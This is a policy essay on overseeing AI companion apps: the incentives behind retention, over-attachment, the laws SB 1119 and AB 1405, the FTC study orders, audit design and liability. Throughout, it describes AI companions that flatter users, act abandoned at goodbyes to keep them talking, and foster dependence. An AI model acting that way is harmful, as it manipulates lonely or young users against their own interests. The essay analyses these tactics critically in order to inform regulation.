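Suppose an AI companion asks a lonely man about his day every evening, listens patiently and wishes him good night. A tester could read any one conversation and find it kind. In New York it would also be legal, because he is a verified adult. After eight months he no longer tells anyone else about his day. No single message caused this, so a test that grades single messages can't detect it.

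DarkBench and INTIMA both grade replies to prepared prompts. In the British trial, people's sadness at the end of each week grew over the month, even with the coldest version of the model. A benchmark would have given that version the same good score on the first and last days.

Longer tests would help catch changes in the chatbot's behaviour. A developer could quickly simulate 200 evenings of conversation between a user and the companion, and check whether the companion becomes more possessive or stops mentioning other people. These tests wouldn't show whether a person would become attached, because a simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer.

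New York's rule on memory takes another approach by preventing the chatbot from building on what a minor told it before. A companion couldn't ask on Tuesday about the argument that a girl described on Monday. This may weaken attachment, but the sycophantic chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no memory and still made people feel more understood over time. The rule could also backfire. If the girl mentioned an eating disorder last week and asks for a strict diet today, the chatbot may not use what she said. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, for adults as well as minors. Newsroom America reports that the company's new Spec has a section on how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

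Rules on the model's behaviour can limit features that probably speed up attachment, but checking whether people are becoming over-attached requires following real users for months. Developers already hold much of the data needed for this, and outsiders would have to get it from them.

### Features around the model

Tests of the model alone would miss the daily in-app currency and constant notifications that Rauh and colleagues found in Linky. Companies' written rules have the same limit. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product.

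State laws cover some of these features. Oregon's rule on rewards might well cover the daily currency, at least for minors, if a court agreed that the currency was meant to maximise use. Washington's list covers purchases presented as necessary to the relationship and prompts to come back for companionship. A notification such as "Your 40-day streak ends tonight" is less clearly covered because it doesn't mention a relationship. New York's definition mostly concerns what a chatbot generates during an interaction, so it might not apply to a notification that arrives while the app is closed.

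This is the easiest gap to close, because anyone who installs an app can see its rewards, menus and notifications, and lawmakers have plenty of practice writing rules about such things. They could apply each ban to the whole product and require tests of the app as users get it. For example, a state could require companion apps to let users switch off all messages with one tap, and forbid the apps to reward users for switching them back on. Some features would still be hard to see from outside, such as a system that times each notification by predicting when a particular user is loneliest. An inspector with a week-old test account might never receive such a notification.

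### Adults

Suppose two sisters in Seattle, aged 17 and 19, use the same companion app. From January, if the company knows the younger sister's age, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from acting abandoned when she says goodbye. It can let the companion act that way with the older sister, who is entitled to a notice that the companion isn't human, repeated every three hours, and to a referral if she mentions suicide.

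New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, gives adults much the same two protections (WSHU, 2025). The repeated notice will reach few people, because Character.AI's average user spends 75 minutes a day on the service and would stop long before a second notice was due. Users who did see it would already know what it told them.

The laws mostly leave adults unprotected, though adults make up most users, even on Character.AI. The best evidence that these tactics and designs affect anyone also comes from adults, since the farewell experiments and the British trial both studied them.

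Lawmakers could close part of the gap by making bans that cover only minors apply to adults too, though there are good reasons not to do this with every ban. Applying New York's list to adults would outlaw companions that express affection or remember a user's troubles. Many adults pay for these features, including the man who bought a companion that shared his experience of autism. Such a law would also likely face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

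The ban on manipulative farewells is easier to extend to adults. An adult who says goodbye has already decided to leave, and a rule that makes the companion accept the goodbye protects that decision instead of overriding it. The same reasoning would apply to cancelling a subscription or deleting an account. It wouldn't apply to warmth that an adult has asked for and enjoys, although in the British trial it was warmth that made people more attached.

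## What would oversight of incentives involve, and has it worked in other fields?

Oversight of incentives means outside rules or checks on what a company measures, rewards, earns from and is liable for. At Lantern, it would deal with the daily return rate itself. A rule about goodbyes stops one thing that Lantern's companion might do, but the company will go on looking for other ways to raise that rate.

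### What could change at Lantern

Lantern released version B of its app because slightly more users came back each day. Nobody counted the heavily attached users, whose share had doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%. Each measure below would have affected that decision differently, and a determined company could evade any of them.

| Measure | What would change at Lantern | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to metrics and A/B tests | A regulator or auditor sees why version B won and what nobody counted | Stop recording awkward results |
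| A wellbeing measure that can block a launch | Version B waits until Lantern shows it doesn't make more users heavily attached | Pick a measure that rarely moves |
| Limits on pay tied to engagement | Managers earn the same bonus whichever version wins | Promote the managers whose retention rises |
| Bans on certain design goals | Lantern may not set out to make users dependent | Call the goal "satisfaction" |
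| Bans on certain revenue sources | Lantern may not sell credits for each message | Earn the money from the same users in another way |
| A duty of loyalty | Lantern may not put revenue ahead of users' interests | Argue that users like version B |
| Liability for harm | Lantern compensates the users whom version B injures | Settle quietly, or go bankrupt |

How strict a launch-blocking measure is depends on who has to prove what. The results from a survey of a tenth of Lantern's test users could have been due to chance, so a rule that blocked launches only when harm was proven would let version B through.

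Drug regulators sometimes reverse the burden of proof with a non-inferiority test, which requires the maker of a new drug to show that it isn't worse than the old one by more than a set amount. Suppose Lantern had to show that a new version raised heavy attachment by less than 0.05 percentage points. With 5,000 people surveyed in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.15 points, so even a version that looked as safe as the old one would fail. If Lantern assessed all 50,000 people in each group, the margin of error would fall to just under 0.05 points and that version would barely pass, but Version B would fail with either sample size.

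Lantern couldn't get 50,000 people to answer a survey, but it could estimate attachment from their conversations, as OpenAI has done. Somebody would still have to choose the margin, and a company that chose its own could make the test as easy to pass as it liked. For an app with 20 million users, a margin of 0.05 percentage points is 10,000 people.

Limits on pay address how managers spend their time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the others, so a flat salary may produce better work overall. A Lantern manager with a $20,000 bonus tied to retention will sensibly spend the week on notifications instead of a survey about users' sleep. Adding a bonus for low attachment might not help, because it would give the same manager a reason to measure attachment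 badly.

### What a regulator can demand to see

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Its announcement focuses on children and teenagers, but many of the questions cover users of every age.

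The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to document every way it makes or plans to make money from a companion, and any link it has found between that money and how much people use the product. Companies must also hand over their plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including what they told investors. They must report monthly revenue from each source by age group, and how many employees work on engagement and on safety.

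If Lantern had received this order, it would have had to produce the plan that led from the board's revenue target to version B. The FTC also wants to know which protective measures each company considered, why it rejected any of them, and the job title of whoever approved each release. The answers could show whether managers didn't know about a harm, discounted it or accepted it.

The usage figures are less useful for finding over-attachment. The FTC asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of users' daily minutes. Even with version B, heavily attached users made up only 0.3% of Lantern's test group, which is too few to show up in a 95th percentile. The companies could have reported the 99th and 99.9th percentiles with almost no extra work.

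An order of this kind doesn't require a company to change anything, and the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, warns that the agency often needs years to collect the answers, write a report and approve its release. Lantern would ship about 50 new versions of its model in two years.

Telling users how a company earns its money would be quicker and cheaper, but an experiment on financial conflicts of interest is a reason for caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

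Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and students then guessed $14. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $20 if the student didn't know about the payment, and students guessed $17. When the student did know, these advisers suggested $24 and students guessed $18. Disclosure led students to subtract an extra $3 from the advice, but the advisers had added $4. Perhaps the advisers felt it was acceptable to mislead a student who had been warned, or they expected the student to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate.

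The first explanation can't apply directly to a chatbot, which has no conscience for a warning to relieve. But if every user saw a notice saying that Lantern profits when they return, Lantern could still use A/B tests to find the replies that worked best on people who had seen it. The experiment also used strangers and jars of coins, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may discount its words less than those students did. None of this is an argument against disclosure to the FTC, which doesn't rely on a companion for advice and can check what a company tells it.

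### An auditor whom the company pays

California has gone furthest in placing outside oversight within companion companies. Its governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship across conversations, so it probably reaches some general assistants as well as companion apps. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027 and apply only to companies that let children use their chatbots.

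Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps against them. An independent auditor must then check its compliance, by January 2029 for existing products and every two years after that. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), entitles the auditor to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The auditor's report must cover the company's tests of its own safeguards and whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

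Lantern's auditor could therefore read its risk assessment. The law doesn't mention retention targets, bonuses, revenue or the A/B tests used to decide on a release, so the auditor's access to those would depend on whether it is considered reasonably necessary. There is a decent argument that it is, because SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, and an auditor can hardly judge those measures without knowing what the company trains the chatbot to do. Lantern's lawyers would presumably reply that the law concerns safeguards, not business plans. Lantern could also require the auditor to do all the reading on its premises and restrict note-taking.

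A company must also undergo an audit before making any substantial change that increases the risk to children, but only if its own assessment shows the increase. The people whose judgement is in doubt therefore decide whether to call in the auditor. If Lantern honestly but wrongly concluded that version B was harmless, it could release that version and wait for the next scheduled audit.

Most specialist companion companies will not need an auditor for years, because until 2032 the requirement exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Neither Character.AI nor Replika has come close to that revenue.

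The public will also see little of the results. The company must post a high-level summary and send a longer one to the state attorney general, who can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required yearly audits, given the attorney general every report and let approved researchers study the reports.

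In an April letter to senators, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless the legislature amended it. They said everyone affected could take part in the legislative process, in contrast to recent proposals to settle the matter by ballot initiative. That is a fair point about writing complicated rules, and companies know things about their products that lawmakers don't. But users attached to a companion AI rarely have a lobbyist, so negotiating with the industry may well produce weaker audits than the public would choose. The letter doesn't show whether its signatories caused the changes to the audits.

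The weakest part of the audit is how the auditor gets paid. A second law signed that month, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors of AI systems to register with the state from 2029. They may not check their own work, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must record any important evidence they couldn't get, which would expose a company that withheld its A/B tests. But under this law, reasonable payment from the audited company is not in itself a conflict of interest, and neither law provides another source of money. Lantern would choose its auditor, pay it and decide whether to hire it again.

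Researchers have tested almost exactly this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

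Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This modest fall came from changing how the auditors worked, while the pollution limits stayed the same.

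The Gujarat trial is the best evidence available on how to design an audit, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It suggests that SB 1119 uses the audit design that failed there. California could instead charge every company a fee, assign the auditors itself and have a second firm repeat a sample of their work. The trial can't show which of these changes matters most, because the plants got them all together.

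The pollution example may also make oversight of AI look more promising than it is. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, and another can check the reading the next day. No comparable instrument measures over-attachment, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard is reasonable. Repeat checks would work better for narrower facts, such as whether Lantern reported all its A/B tests or how often its companion discourages users from ending a conversation.

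### Experts whom the company appoints

Some developers consult outside experts voluntarily. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members study subjects such as mental health and children's use of technology. OpenAI chose the members and said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

Such a council may do some good. A psychologist might tell product managers that a small rise in attachment deserves a second look, and they might listen more readily to someone they invited. Helen could get similar help by describing Maya to a friend, but she would choose the friend, decide what to say, and feel free to ignore the advice. In the same way, a council that a company appoints, briefs and can overrule is giving advice. It becomes outside oversight only if someone else controls at least some of those things.

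Meta ceded some control over content decisions to its Oversight Board, which reviews what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It funded the board with $130 million in a separate trust and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta may decline them. The board therefore has considerable independence over a narrow question, but it cannot stop a release or set an engagement target. A wellbeing council with similar funding, a right to see A/B tests and the power to delay a launch would be a much stronger check than any developer has yet created.

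### Taking away part of the reward

A regulator could make over-attachment less profitable without directly regulating Lantern's managers. Time limits do this for companies that earn more from longer use. SB 1119 limits children to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots unless a parent changes the setting.

In Lantern's test, the 75 extra heavily attached users accounted for more than half of the hours that version B added each day. A two-hour daily cap for all users would reduce their share to about 37%. Lantern would then have less to gain from them, whatever its managers intended. But the cap would do nothing about the daily return rate, because someone who uses the full two hours every day still counts as a returning user.

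Meta has accepted a similar limit on social media. In August 2026 it settled claims by 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. The California Attorney General had alleged that Meta built features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use by young people. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the judgment requires Meta to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default. Meta has six months to make the changes.

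Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". The point is sound, though Meta has an obvious interest in binding its competitors. Character.AI's teenage users also looked for other apps. A settlement that limits one company protects fewer people than a law that imposes the same limit on every company.

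Rules can also forbid a purpose. The December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like AI services prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. That would cover a company whose plans openly include making users dependent. It would be much harder to apply to Lantern, whose only stated goal is a higher daily return rate and whose engineers would truthfully say they never set out to make anyone dependent. A rule against releasing a version that measurably increases dependence would apply regardless of the company's purpose.

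The most direct approach is to ban a source of income, which SB 1119 does to a small extent. It bars companies from using what a child confides in a chat to target ads, and from letting a chatbot present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Companies may still show a child ads based on goods or services the child mentions during the session, so a long conversation can still earn them money.

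Britain tried a much broader ban, on commission for financial advisers. Until the end of 2012, investment companies paid commission to advisers who recommended their products. An adviser who put a client's £50,000 into a fund that paid 3% commission earned £1,500, but earned nothing for choosing a fund that paid none. The regulator then banned commission on new advice about retail investments, and clients had to pay advisers directly.

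In a 2014 review for the regulator, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales shifted away from products that had paid high commission, as one would expect if commission had been distorting advice. The evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the ban applied to the whole country at once, so the review could only compare the years before and after it. Advisers also had to meet higher qualification standards from the same date.

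A drawback of the ban was that the share of retail investments people bought without advice rose from about 40% in 2011–12 to around two-thirds in 2014–15. Some of these buyers were happy to use websites, but others probably didn't want to pay several hundred pounds for advice that had seemed free.

A British financial adviser could give up commission and charge the client instead, which separated the adviser's income from the choice of fund. But a companion AI company that gives up ads and credits still earns more when subscribers stay. Banning per-message credits would at least stop the heaviest users from being worth eight times as much as someone who chats for half an hour. A company on flat subscriptions might even want its heaviest users to log off sooner, though not to cancel.

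### Making harm expensive

Under liability, companies can design and price their products as they like but must pay for the damage they cause. In principle, this gives Lantern a reason to look for harms that no regulator has thought of, but only if it expects to have to pay for them.

Suppose version B makes 30,000 more people heavily attached, and each stays subscribed for an extra year at $10 a month. Lantern earns $3.6 million from them. If 1% of them suffer serious harm worth $50,000 each, the damage comes to $15 million, and a company that had to pay for all of it would drop version B. But if only one in 20 of those 300 people sues and wins, Lantern pays $750,000 and keeps most of the money. About a quarter of the 300 would have to sue and win to wipe out the gain.

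In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that courts set damages by dividing the harm by the chance that the company has to pay for it. Lantern would then owe $1 million to each person who won. Courts don't generally calculate damages this way, and to do so they would need some idea of how many injured users never sue.

SB 1119 relies partly on public prosecutors, who don't have to wait for users to complain. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. At the lower rate, a violation that affected 720 children could cost Lantern its whole year's gain. Children can also sue for actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress. A teenager who had quietly stopped seeing friends might not qualify. The law gives adults no right to sue.

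The Meta settlement shows that liability can get results, though even a huge sum can be relatively small. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. It quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports him, since Meta settled less than ten days into a trial in which four states were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI, a think tank. But California's legislature was considering new rules at the same time, so the trial may not be the only reason Meta settled.

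Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the sum "peanuts". Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion and reports that the payments will run for ten years. The payments come to at most $1.7 billion a year, or about three days' revenue. Whether they deter Meta depends on how much it earned from the features in dispute. If the features brought in less than 1% of revenue, the settlement outweighs what Meta gained from them. If they brought in 5%, Meta gained far more than it will pay, before legal fees.

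Small companies pose the opposite problem, because one that is already bankrupt, like Character.AI, has little to fear from another claim. Legislators could require companion companies to carry insurance, as many places do for drivers. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask how many users were heavily attached before setting a premium.

Liability can also discourage developers from studying their users, as Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI might. Requiring companies to count attached users would stop them from avoiding the subject and give courts better evidence. Liability would therefore work better alongside access to a company's data than as a replacement for it.

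### The argument for going past the replies

A different target for a company's A/B tests would change which candidate wins, whereas a ban on one tactic only removes a single candidate. In the earlier example of a user who had quarrelled with her sister, the flattering answer won once users' approval carried enough weight in training. If a rule banned only that answer, approval would still carry the same weight, and training would soon favour another flattering answer. Lowering that weight would change the outcome for every answer of the same kind, including those legislators had not anticipated.

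*Engagement-Optimized Care*, a May 2026 study of people who use general assistants for emotional support, states this view most strongly. It argues that accountability should focus on a chatbot's design and incentives rather than on its individual answers or its response to a crisis. The researchers interviewed 18 American adults, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had started with ordinary tasks and gradually begun to confide in the assistant. One said of this change, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Several saw the risks but continued to use the assistant this way.

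These accounts support the half of the argument about gradually increasing reliance. The study provides much less evidence about incentives, because the researchers observed users, not companies, and didn't compare assistants whose developers earned money in different ways. Participants also said they relied on chatbots because therapy was too expensive or had too long a waiting list, and changing developers' incentives wouldn't remove either problem. One participant couldn't afford even an online service's reduced rate.

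*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces harmful traits to underlying causes such as commercial incentives, training on engagement and short design cycles, and treats each cause as a place where someone could intervene. It presents these links as hypotheses for others to test. One of the traits is that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left their owner on good terms. An AI companion could also part on good terms with a user who no longer needed it, much as a good therapist would. No rule on replies forbids a company to build that ending, but a company that depends on retaining users has little reason to.

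### Objections

Every business wants its customers to return. A bakery that tries several recipes and keeps the one that brings people back is doing what Lantern did, and nobody proposes to audit it for manipulation. Chai's experiment showed that users return partly because replies improve, so a ban on tracking retention would deprive developers of useful information. These points rule out a general rule against seeking repeat customers. But a companion AI, unlike a bakery's bread, can learn which users are lonely and ask them to stay. The same points are therefore much weaker arguments against requiring companies to count heavily attached users alongside returning ones, or against keeping return rates out of the training of a companion's emotional replies.

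The measures in the table mostly don't require a regulator to establish the motives of Lantern's engineers, which would be hard to do. A regulator can instead examine targets, bonus schemes and launch criteria, which a company with hundreds of employees has to write down. The FTC requested such documents in its order. The more likely problem is that inspection will change what people write. Managers who expect an auditor may discuss attachment by phone and put only the positive findings in a report. Automatic records of A/B tests are harder to manipulate, so an auditor should start with those.

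Companies will also try to evade rules about pay and targets. After Britain banned commission, its regulator examined 26 insurers and advisory firms and found that more than half had made agreements, for services such as training or research, that could create the same conflict. A developer could evade a rule more subtly. Meta's researchers chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because hearts correlated with retention, so a company forbidden to train on retention could train on hearts and get much of the same result. An auditor with access to the data could test for this by checking how closely any new signal tracks the forbidden one. A rule can still be useful when some companies evade it. After the ban, British sales moved away from the products that had paid high commission.

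The objection that adults may choose their companions is strong against rules on warmth but weaker against rules on incentives, most of which don't forbid an adult anything. A man who wants an affectionate companion could still have one if its maker had to report how many users were heavily attached, and he might choose better if that figure were public. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want to want, and give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. A company that tests what keeps people talking learns a lot about what they want now but almost nothing about what they want to want.

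But adults could lose a service they value if a ban on ads or credits led companies to close their free tiers. People with little money would lose access first, as some British savers probably lost access to advice. These users would include people like the participants who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't pay for therapy. Before banning a source of income, a regulator would need to know how many such users there are and whether they have alternatives.
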